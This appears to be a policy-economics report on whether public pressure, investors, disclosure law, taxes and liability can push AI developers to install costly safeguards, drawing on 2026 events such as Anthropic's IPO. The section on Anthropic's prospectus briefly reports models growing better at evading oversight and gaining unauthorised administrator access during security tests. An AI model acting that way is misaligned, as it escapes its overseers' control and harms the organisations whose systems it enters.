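The Hugging Face hack is the event most likely to have changed what a developer did. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development when a model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Several experts told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*) that the hack appeared to meet this definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, but admitted that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether it thought the models had reached the critical level, and promised a technical report.

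Within a month OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold, and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

Public criticism may have contributed, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its security had failed, SB 53 required it to follow its framework, and the hack had alarmed Washington. The criticism also followed a real break-in that OpenAI itself had disclosed. Pressure that begins after an incident can help with dangers that are preceded by smaller incidents. It would come too late for the commuter at the railway station if the nerve agent attack were the first warning.

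### Telling one developer from another

A fracking disclosure form named the company that ran the well. It was also easy to know whom to blame for the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI admitted it. A nerve agent attack would be harder to trace to a developer. The attacker might have used several models, and only their developers would have records of the attacker's exchanges with each one.

Several groups try to compare developers before anything goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is AI's closest equivalent to a newspaper's list of the worst polluters. Its reviewers moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. They gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

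According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. Mistral has a commercial interest in that view, but its objection illustrates how safety grades depend on what the reviewers consider important, which makes them harder to agree on than a measurement of the salt in a river. Meta's rise fits the idea that rankings spur companies to improve, but the ranking alone can't establish why Meta did better.

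When the public can't tell developers apart, it blames the whole industry, which weakens each company's incentive to be careful. Suppose public anger costs five similar developers $750 million a year in total, shared equally. If one of them installs the safeguard, the total falls by a fifth, to $600 million, and each developer's share falls from $150 million to $120 million. The careful developer saves only $30 million, which is less than the $150 million gap it had to cover, and each of its four rivals saves the same amount without installing the safeguard.

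### Warnings without a remedy

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Posts about it drew 142 million views on X alone within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

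Other insiders had issued such warnings for years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why this one spread when so many others had not. An implicit tax that depends on which post goes viral poorly reflects how much harm a company risks causing, and the company can't predict the tax when deciding whether to buy a safeguard.

The warnings also gave the public little to act on. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took them seriously but called them vague and impossible to validate. In 1989 *The Philadelphia Inquirer* could name the biggest polluters in Pennsylvania, whereas its *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported a researcher's concern that two companies were building models too powerful to control. A customer of either company would not have learned from the article which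 precaution was missing.

For the largest risks, campaigners may have no specific precaution to demand. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent models, which means making them act as their developers intend. Campaigners therefore tend to demand that companies stop. The nonprofits that sued five developers on November 12 want a judge to halt the development and deployment of new models. A week later, more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Fracking companies gave in to demands that let them keep drilling, but there was little sign that protest could make them stop.

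Many insiders seem to doubt that publicity is enough. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Conscientious staff face the same problem as conscientious customers. A researcher who resigns makes the company pay for a replacement, but leaves its decisions to less worried people.

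### The lawsuit and the statement against Anthropic

The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, argue that the developers are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they cite known cyberattacks by AI systems and executives' acknowledgements that the technology could destroy humanity. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. If such remarks hurt the companies in court, executives may make fewer of them, and the public would lose one of its main sources of information.

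The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and timed it for November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the nonprofit charges that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They included Oliver Hart, who co-wrote the model in which boycotts achieve little unless nearly everyone is highly responsible.

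Unlike the September warnings, the statement singled out one company and a specific decision. But it targeted the developer that had made the strongest promise. Rivals that had never made a comparable promise could not be criticized for abandoning one, so a company that fears such campaigns may be safest if it promises little.

| Episode in 2026 | Where the information came from | What the developers did next |
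|---|---|---|
| Staff warnings, September 8 | Volunteers: current and former employees | Continued development, but promised outside evaluators more access |
| Lawsuit, November 12 | Executives' public remarks and known incidents | No visible change by early December |
| Statement against Anthropic, November 18 | Anthropic's published policies, its pitch to investors and its lobbying | Anthropic sold its shares as planned |
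| Outside evaluators, October and November | Voluntary agreements between developers and evaluators | Let outsiders examine internal work, within limits |

Neither SB 53's publication rules nor leaks supplied much of this information. The closest example came from three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew.

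### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers could meet the demand for outside evaluators' access without giving up their business. In September Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October it gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions.

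OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on September 12 by promising the same. This is the best example from 2026 of a race to the top, but OpenAI delivered less than Altman promised. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

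NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The White House accord makes it hard to say how much public pressure contributed.

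METR's early work at Anthropic gives some idea of what the public gains from outside review. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A developer's own summary doesn't give readers this kind of assessment, from someone who has seen confidential evidence and can say publicly where the company might be wrong.

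Readers could not check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had removed nothing from an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it could have vetoed all of it, but that review relied only on a report the company had written. Evaluators who look deeper find more that could speed up a rival, so the public may have to take the most important findings on trust.

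When evaluators can say what they weren't allowed to see, readers can tell whether they found no problem or weren't allowed to look for one. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, for which it is sending six people for four months.

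In the safeguard example, an evaluator could confirm that the safeguard is missing, raising the chance of discovery from one in ten to near certainty. The loss of goodwill needed to make the developer act would fall from $1.5 billion to $150 million. But the companies most likely to invite evaluators are those with the least to hide.

### Voters and data centres

The public acted more decisively against data centres, which American voters opposed through local ballot measures on November 3. According to Axios, much of the backlash against AI before the September warnings had been about tangible problems such as lost jobs, power bills and data centres.

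Local campaigns against data centres had nearly everything that made pressure on polluters work. Residents could see the data centre and read their own electricity bills, they knew which project was responsible, and they had a simple remedy in refusing it. They also had a vote with legal force, and a developer can't ignore a town's ban on construction the way it can ignore criticism on social media.

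Opposition to data centres does little to make models safer, though. A town that turns one away imposes the same cost whether or not the developer has installed the safeguard, so the $150 million gap is unchanged. The developer can also build elsewhere and train the same model. Residents who voted against the data centre avoid the noise and higher bills, but they are as exposed as anyone else to an attack carried out with that model.

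### When danger attracts customers

An AI developer may gain from sounding dangerous, whereas a steelworks can't use its smoke as a selling point. A model that could break into a bank is probably also good at ordinary programming. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its first "High" rating for cyber risk, it was also promoting the model's improved coding. Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour large incumbents. Duncan Weldon, in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), notes that cynics can see why companies would talk up the power of their technology before selling shares.

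If the critics are right, bad publicity can benefit a developer. Suppose a frightening report costs a developer $150 million in goodwill but leads businesses to believe that its model is the most capable, which brings in $200 million of profit. The report then acts as a $50 million subsidy instead of an implicit tax.

A company can also look responsible by offering to slow down on a condition unlikely to be met, and carry on as before. In June Anthropic proposed a global system for suspending the most advanced AI development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon.

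The theory fits the September warnings less well. Coxon had resigned, and insisted the warnings were not a marketing stunt. The State of AI also points out that a company about to sell shares is unlikely to want headlines in which its own head of alignment science admits there is no plan. Some staff evidently believe what they say, even if their employers sometimes profit from it.

Whether publicity about danger helps or hurts a developer probably depends on what people learn. Customers learn something good about a product when they hear that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous. But they learn nothing about how well it works from hearing that the company skipped a $200 million safeguard, so that news is much harder to turn into an advertisement, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to get.

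## Whether investors would punish risks to outsiders

Investors have a stronger legal right to bad news than the public does. A company that sells shares on an American exchange must disclose the important risks to their value, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Large funds can also pay analysts to read a safety report closely. If investors sold a careless developer's shares, the company would find it more expensive to raise money, and executives who own its shares would lose money.

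A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so news of a danger lowers its price only by as much as shareholders expect to lose. They can lose money through court damages, fines, lost customers or new regulation. If an accident hurts strangers but doesn't reduce the company's profits, shareholders have no financial reason to sell.

### What the safeguard is worth to shareholders

Suppose the accident in the safeguard example would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business but nothing in damages. Cutting the yearly chance from 3% to 1% would then save shareholders an average of $100 million a year. Customers would pay another $50 million a year, but the safeguard costs $200 million a year, so installing it would lose the company an average of $50 million a year. Well-informed investors would therefore prefer the company to leave it out. If they want a 10% yearly return, installing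 it would lower the company's value by about $500 million.

The answer changes quickly if investors expect courts to send some of the harm back to the company.

| What shareholders expect the accident to cost the company | Safeguard's yearly value to shareholders | Yearly value to shareholders and customers together | Does that cover the $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in lost business | $100 million | $150 million | No |
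| $7.5 billion in lost business | $150 million | $200 million | Just |
| $5 billion in lost business and a 10% chance of paying outsiders' $100 billion in full | $300 million | $350 million | Yes |
| $5 billion in lost business and certain payment of the $100 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.15 billion | Yes |

The safeguard would break even with just a 2.5% chance of having to pay outsiders in full. Investors have an advantage over courts because they can act on that chance years before any accident. But they care about outsiders because of the prospect of damages, which disclosure only helps them estimate.

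Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), so a catastrophe that investigators traced to its models could easily cost its shareholders more than $7.5 billion.

Much of the loss may fall on developers other than the one responsible, though. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's own business. Suppose such a backlash would cost five developers $5 billion each, and one developer's safeguard cuts the annual chance of it by two percentage points. The safeguard saves the industry an expected $500 million a year, but that developer's shareholders get only $100 million of it.

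### The case for standard disclosures

The formula that Tomei and colleagues apply to AI investments makes the same omission easy to see:

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

As with customers, *E*(*X*) is the average private return. The penalty for risk is the investor's risk aversion (*λ*) times the standard deviation of that return (*σ*). Neither term includes outsiders' losses, however risk-averse the investor is.

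Investors' nervousness can still help outsiders by accident. With $5 billion at stake, the safeguard cuts the standard deviation of the developer's yearly losses from about $850 million to $500 million. An investor who owned nothing else would want the safeguard if *λ* were at least 0.14. But most investors spread their money over many companies, so one company's bad luck barely affects them and their *λ* for this risk is close to zero. Tomei and colleagues add that *λ* is low during periods of AI hype, when investors put money into projects with more variable results.

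They nonetheless think standardized disclosures would make investors more useful. In their view, uncertainty about AI risk is itself a market failure, because companies don't properly measure their own risks or put a price on their externalities. An investor can't easily compare a developer that reports a "High" danger rating with one that reports a test score of 49%. If all developers reported the same things in the same form, investors could compare them before committing money, insurers could set premiums, and auditors could check the claims.

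Their case study of investors' checks is BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars in clean-up, fines and compensation, so an investor who had noticed the company's poor safety beforehand would have saved money. That supports the argument for disclosure, but the saving depended on laws that made BP pay.

Tomei and colleagues also suggest that catastrophe bonds could emerge for AI disasters. Buyers of these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest rate would give the public an estimate of the danger from investors who lose money if they underestimate it. But insurers sell these bonds to cover claims they might have to pay, so the bonds would not put a price on harm that nobody has to compensate.

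### Losses too large for shareholders to bear

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $50 billion owes $100 billion in damages, its shareholders don't have to pay the other $50 billion.

Shareholders in a $1.5 trillion company could lose far more than $100 billion, so the cap on their losses makes no difference for an accident of that size. The cap matters when the harm exceeds the company's value. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of adding $300 billion to the company's value and a 10% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, for which the company is fully liable. Releasing the model would cost society $730 billion on average. Shareholders, who can lose only their $1.5 trillion, would gain $120 billion on average and would want the company to release it.

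A small developer's shareholders reach the cap much sooner. If the company is worth less than $7.5 billion, they would not want the $200 million safeguard even if courts always awarded full damages. Shareholders in a failing company have almost nothing left to lose and may welcome a gamble that could save it.

The risk of human extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one share to another. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who believes this gains no protection by selling Anthropic's shares and buying government bonds, or by betting against the shares, because no investor would survive to use the money.

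Investors therefore compare how their investments would do if humanity survives, and in that case a leading AI developer might do extremely well. They could also respond to the danger by saving less and spending more now, which would make it more expensive for every company to raise money, not just AI developers. A developer's share price could even rise on news that extinction had become more likely, if the same news showed that its technology was improving faster than expected, so a high share price is not evidence that investors think the extinction risk is small.

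### Investors who own a little of everything

Many pension funds and index funds own shares in thousands of companies, including some that an AI disaster would hurt. Suppose a fund owns the same small percentage of every listed company. The safeguard still costs the developer's shareholders $50 million a year more than it saves them. But the fund gains overall if the accident would cost other listed companies more than $2.5 billion, because cutting the yearly chance of a $2.5 billion loss by 2 percentage points is worth $50 million. The $2.5 billion is only 2.5% of the outsiders' total loss, and listed companies could easily lose more than that from closed railways, cancelled travel and damaged power stations.

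This is the best argument that investors could protect outsiders. The backlash that would hit all five developers also matters to this fund, since it owns all five. The fund doesn't have to bring millions of people into a negotiation, as the neighbours of a steelworks would, because its investors have already pooled their savings.

The fund's interest would not affect the developer's share price, though. The fund benefits from the safeguard through its other shares, and would even if it owned none of the developer's, so it has no reason to pay more for shares in a careful developer. It would have to use its votes or persuade the managers instead. In the model by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, voting worked much better than selling shares.

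At the AI developers that listed in 2026, outside investors have little voting power. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a similar arrangement. Its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its share-sale documents, describes how Elon Musk's own class of shares lets him choose a majority of the board. These founders could refuse a safeguard even if every outside investor wanted it.

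Index funds can't credibly threaten to sell either, because they promise to hold whatever is in the index. The index company MSCI arranged to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of November, and Dina cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. These funds would buy the same amount whether or not Anthropic had the safeguard.

A fund that owns shares across the whole market also owns the chipmakers, the data-centre builders and the companies that hope to cut costs with AI. If a safeguard delayed a new model by six months, the fund might lose more from slower growth across its portfolio than it gained in safety.

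Company profits are also a poor measure of harm to people. If an attack kills 10,000 people, the families' grief and most of the value of the lost lives don't appear in any company's accounts. The commuter at the railway station owned no shares, and her death would reduce the fund's returns only to the extent that a company lost a worker or a customer.

### What companies tell investors about AI

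Listed American companies must report certain important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days, on a form called an 8-K. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) studied more than 7,800 of these filings on AI. In about two-thirds of them, companies were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news.

Annual reports contain more warnings about AI but little detail. Strauss and colleagues cite one analysis that found 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk in their latest annual report, and an academic study that found such warnings were mostly superficial. Investors do sometimes sue companies for misleading them about AI. They brought 7 such class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

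Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to copy its 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which seems to have led companies to report attacks faster and spend more on security. Companies would report important AI incidents on an 8-K and describe every year how they manage AI risk. The SEC would define which incidents count and prosecute companies that lie. Congress would also reverse changes from 2012 that made it easier for large companies to raise private money without reporting publicly. Investors could then reward good risk management with cheaper capital.

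Their test for what to disclose is materiality, which means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the information important. This has an advantage over SB 53's computing threshold because a company would have to report a material incident even if the model that caused it took under 10^26 operations to train.

The same test can leave large risks to outsiders undisclosed. Courts weigh an event's probability against its size, with no fixed cut-off. In the safeguard example, omitting it costs shareholders an average of $100 million a year, which is less than 0.01% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. The company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that investors don't need to know, even though the omission costs outsiders $2 billion a year. If a higher chance of damages made the omission material, investors would hear about it, but that higher chance would already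 give them a reason to want the safeguard.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on October 26, 2026. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

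Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some of its staff share this concern. It also warned that its models were getting better at evading oversight and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Under SB 53, a report of such an incident would be confidential, if the law required one at all. Securities law can therefore inform the public of incidents that an AI disclosure law would not.

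Most of the prospectus describes these dangers as risks to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the harms appear as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus even lists the company's own public warnings as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation".

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of harms from AI, wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about costs to outsiders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against the public's. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that these reports describe effort more than results. A better statement would give campaigners and lawmakers useful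 evidence. Shareholders would still have a financial reason to act only on the costs that might come back to them, though Chakravorti expects that some eventually will.

Mowshowitz reads the same document as Anthropic's attempt to sound like a normal company. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling its models as a mostly routine problem. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it doesn't pursue this. If so, Anthropic has told investors that their profits depend on one of the activities safety researchers fear most.

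SpaceX's filing in May described AI risk more narrowly. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) lists California's and New York's AI safety laws among the threats to the business, along with a "Spicy Mode" in xAI's chatbot that could produce explicit images of people without their consent. One group of investors complained that SpaceX had left out information about staff departures at xAI and whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

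OpenAI has published no prospectus. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that in September the company ruled out going public in 2026, with Sam Altman citing safety risks. Staying private may spare OpenAI some pressure for quick profits, but it also keeps the company exempt from the SEC's disclosure rules.

### How investors reacted

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong despite the company's warnings. Lim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* that the filing lifted markets. Three weeks later, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). On November 19, the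 day after the Center for AI Safety's statement against the company, the shares closed 17% above their $83 offer price.

Anthropic's shares then fell, and closed at $81.91 on November 24, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Dina's explanations are a high initial price, worries about a slowdown in data-centre construction and a wider fall in technology shares. None of them concerns danger to the public.

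This doesn't prove that investors ignored the danger. Anthropic had talked about catastrophe for years, so investors may have already allowed for it in the $83, and nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company without the risk. As in the studies of polluters' share prices, too much other news arrived on the same days to isolate one cause. Still, even after the fall, investors were paying about 40 times Anthropic's sales over the previous year, so there is little sign of a large discount for risk.

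Some analysts expected investors to object to caution instead. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's duty to the public. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted Anthropic to disclose safety incidents and testing, since AI risk could hurt investors through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust. The analyst also advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models. A shareholder in the safeguard example would have the same concern, because protecting outsiders would cost the company $50 million a year.

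## Using disclosed information to set taxes or liability

Shareholders would want the safeguard if they expected their company to pay for the harm it does to outsiders. A government can create that expectation by taxing the risk before an accident or by making the developer pay damages after one. Neither method requires customers or investors to care about strangers. But a tax office has to know how large the risk is, and a court may have to know how careful the developer was. Much of the evidence is inside the company, and disclosure can make some of it available.

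### Putting a price on the risk

A Pigouvian tax on the risk of an accident equals the yearly probability of the accident, *p*, times the loss to outsiders, *O*:

tax = *p* × *O*

The safeguard in the example cuts this tax from $3 billion to $1 billion a year, so the developer spends the $200 million even if customers pay nothing towards it.

The formula for informed buyers used *d* for the fall in the yearly probability, *B* for the buyers' loss and *C* for the yearly cost of the safeguard. With the tax, the developer saves *d* × *O* and can still collect up to *d* × *B* from customers. It therefore gains from any safeguard for which

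*d* × (*B* + *O*) > *C*,

which is also the condition for society to gain. The developer would refuse a safeguard that cost $2.1 billion, and it would be right to, because the total benefit is only $2.05 billion. It would also go on paying $1 billion a year for the risk that remains, which gives it a reason to look for further safeguards, or to withdraw a product that earns less than the harm it threatens.

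The tax office needs several facts, and SB 53 supplies only some of them.

| What the tax office must know | What SB 53 supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | The names of developers above the computing threshold, if they comply | Capable models that took less computing to train |
| Whether the safeguard is in place | Large developers' descriptions of their safeguards | Independent confirmation, and any details the developer redacts |
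| The yearly chance of an accident, with and without the safeguard | Summaries of risk assessments | A probability |
| The loss to outsiders | Nothing beyond the legal definition of a catastrophe | An estimate in dollars |
| What has already gone wrong | Confidential reports of critical safety incidents | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |

Rough figures would be good enough for this safeguard. The developer needs only $150 million on top of what customers pay, so the office could underestimate the $2 billion benefit by a factor of 13 and the developer would still install it. But the tax has to fall when the developer installs the safeguard. If officials can't tell careful developers from careless ones and charge each of them $2 billion, installing the safeguard doesn't lower the tax, and the developer leaves it out. Reliable information about which safeguards a company uses may therefore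 be more useful to the office than a precise estimate of the danger.

Overestimates can also do damage. If the office thought the accident would cost outsiders $1 trillion, it would charge $10 billion a year even with the safeguard in place. The developer might then withdraw a model that was worth several billion dollars a year to the public and whose true expected harm was $1 billion.

### What officials can measure

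Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, examine how well eight kinds of harm from AI could be measured. Data centres' use of electricity and water is among the easiest to measure, because utilities already meter it. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Catastrophic risk is at the other extreme. Faivre and Cen count it as an externality but call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative".

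Governments that can't measure a harm often tax something related to it. For AI, Faivre and Cen's candidates include electricity, computing power, profits and tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. A tax on any of these would raise money, but the developer in the safeguard example would owe about the same with or without the safeguard. A tax on computing power would also reward a developer for training the same dangerous model more efficiently, which Anthropic's 2026 models suggest is possible.

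Tax credits could restore the incentive to install the safeguard. Suppose every large developer owed $500 million a year and got $200 million back for installing it. That is more than the $150 million the developer needs, so it would install the safeguard, and no official would have to estimate a probability. But officials would have to decide which safeguards earned the credit and check that they worked, which is most of the work of writing a safety standard. Developers would also have little reason to invent a better safeguard that did not already qualify for the credit.

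Faivre and Cen see reasons to tax AI besides correcting behaviour. The money could compensate people AI harms or pay for regulators. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The $1 billion a year that one developer would owe with the safeguard in place is at least 100 times that amount. Some of it could fund better measurement, which would make later tax bills more accurate.

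A tax can in principle cover even human extinction, because the government collects it in advance, but the amount would depend almost entirely on a guess at the probability. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would mean a tax of $80 billion a year. That is about four times Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 and would shut the company down. A one-in-100-million chance would mean a tax of $800 million a year, which the company could afford. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell these two probabilities apart.

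### When the developer thinks the regulator is wrong

Even a good official estimate may not be enough if the developer doesn't believe it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using a model with one developer and *N* people. In the first period, the developer can release an AI algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited group. In the second, it can release the algorithm to everyone or withdraw it.

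Each extra user gains *u* from the algorithm, after allowing for any harm to that user, and imposes an expected harm *h* on every person in the population. The developer can charge users the full *u*. Let *χ* be 1 if the developer suffers the harm like any other person, and 0 if it escapes. Without a test to learn from, society should want a release when

*u* ≥ (*N* + *χ*) × *h*,

but the developer wants one whenever

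*u* ≥ *χ* × *h*.

Suppose there are a million people and each user gains $100. Society roughly breaks even if one more user costs each person a hundredth of a cent. A developer that suffers the same harm as everyone else would keep adding users until its own share of the harm from one more user reached $100, a million times as much.

Billing the developer for the actual damage solves the problem if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. This fails when the developer is too optimistic, because it expects a small bill. In the safeguard example, a developer that thought the risks were a twentieth of the regulator's figures would expect the safeguard to save it $100 million a year in later payments. With the customers' $50 million, the total is $150 million, so the developer would leave the safeguard out.

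Charging developers in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, deals with much of this. A developer who thinks a $3 billion bill is absurd can still see that the safeguard would cut it to $1 billion. In the model, it is harder to get the number of test participants right. Optimists expect good results followed by a profitable release, so they value a test more than the regulator does and expose too many people to an unproven product. The ideal tax would offset each developer's optimism, but the regulator can't see what developers believe, and if it asked, they would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their bills.

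A numerical case shows why one tax rate can't suit everyone. In the model, a test on *m* people produces useful information with probability

(*m*/*k*)^*α*,

where *k* is the number of testers that would guarantee it and *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* is a half, a developer that thinks a test is worth twice as much relative to its cost will use four times as many testers. Suppose the ideal number is 10,000. A tax that leads a developer with the regulator's views to choose 10,000 would then lead the optimist to choose 40,000. A higher tax that brings the optimist down to 10,000 would cut the other developer's test to 2,500. A legal limit of 10,000 works for both, because without a tax each would want to test on at least that many people.

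### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend regulating in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the uncertainty is low enough for immediate release and, if it isn't, limits the algorithm to a test group. It then uses the test results to decide whether to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. If the test provides no new information, the regulator is as uncertain as before and withdraws the algorithm. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society without anyone needing to know what the developer believes.

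The case against taxes applies only to those with a single rate per licence sold. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues construct a tax that works as well as their rules. It confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the right number of users, so it amounts to a legal limit enforced through the tax system.

The model also defines success by the regulator's beliefs and assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy keeps a useful product off the market. Even if the mathematics is sound, anyone who trusts developers' judgement more than officials' will find the recommendation much less persuasive.

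SB 53's disclosures would help with such a policy, but a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, when it is too late to require a trial. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries about internal models earlier, but SB 53 gives it no power to limit a release. Anthropic voluntarily limited a release in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers will sometimes test in the way the researchers' model predicts.

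Limited releases reveal more about common harms than about rare disasters. Releasing a model to 10,000 people for three months could show how often it gives bad medical advice. Three months without a catastrophe would give almost no evidence about whether the yearly chance was 3% or 1%, and trusted testers would probably not include anyone planning an attack. Experts would learn more by trying to get the model's help with a nerve agent. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this kind of testing but leave it out of their economic model for simplicity.

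The second stage also requires that the developer can withdraw the algorithm. A developer that lets anyone download a model can't recall the copies. When a release is irreversible, the regulator has to permit or forbid it based on the first estimate alone.

### Making developers pay after the harm

With liability, officials have less to work out in advance. If courts always made the developer compensate outsiders in full, the developer would expect to pay the same on average as under the tax. But the developer, not the government, would have to estimate the amount, using what its own engineers know.

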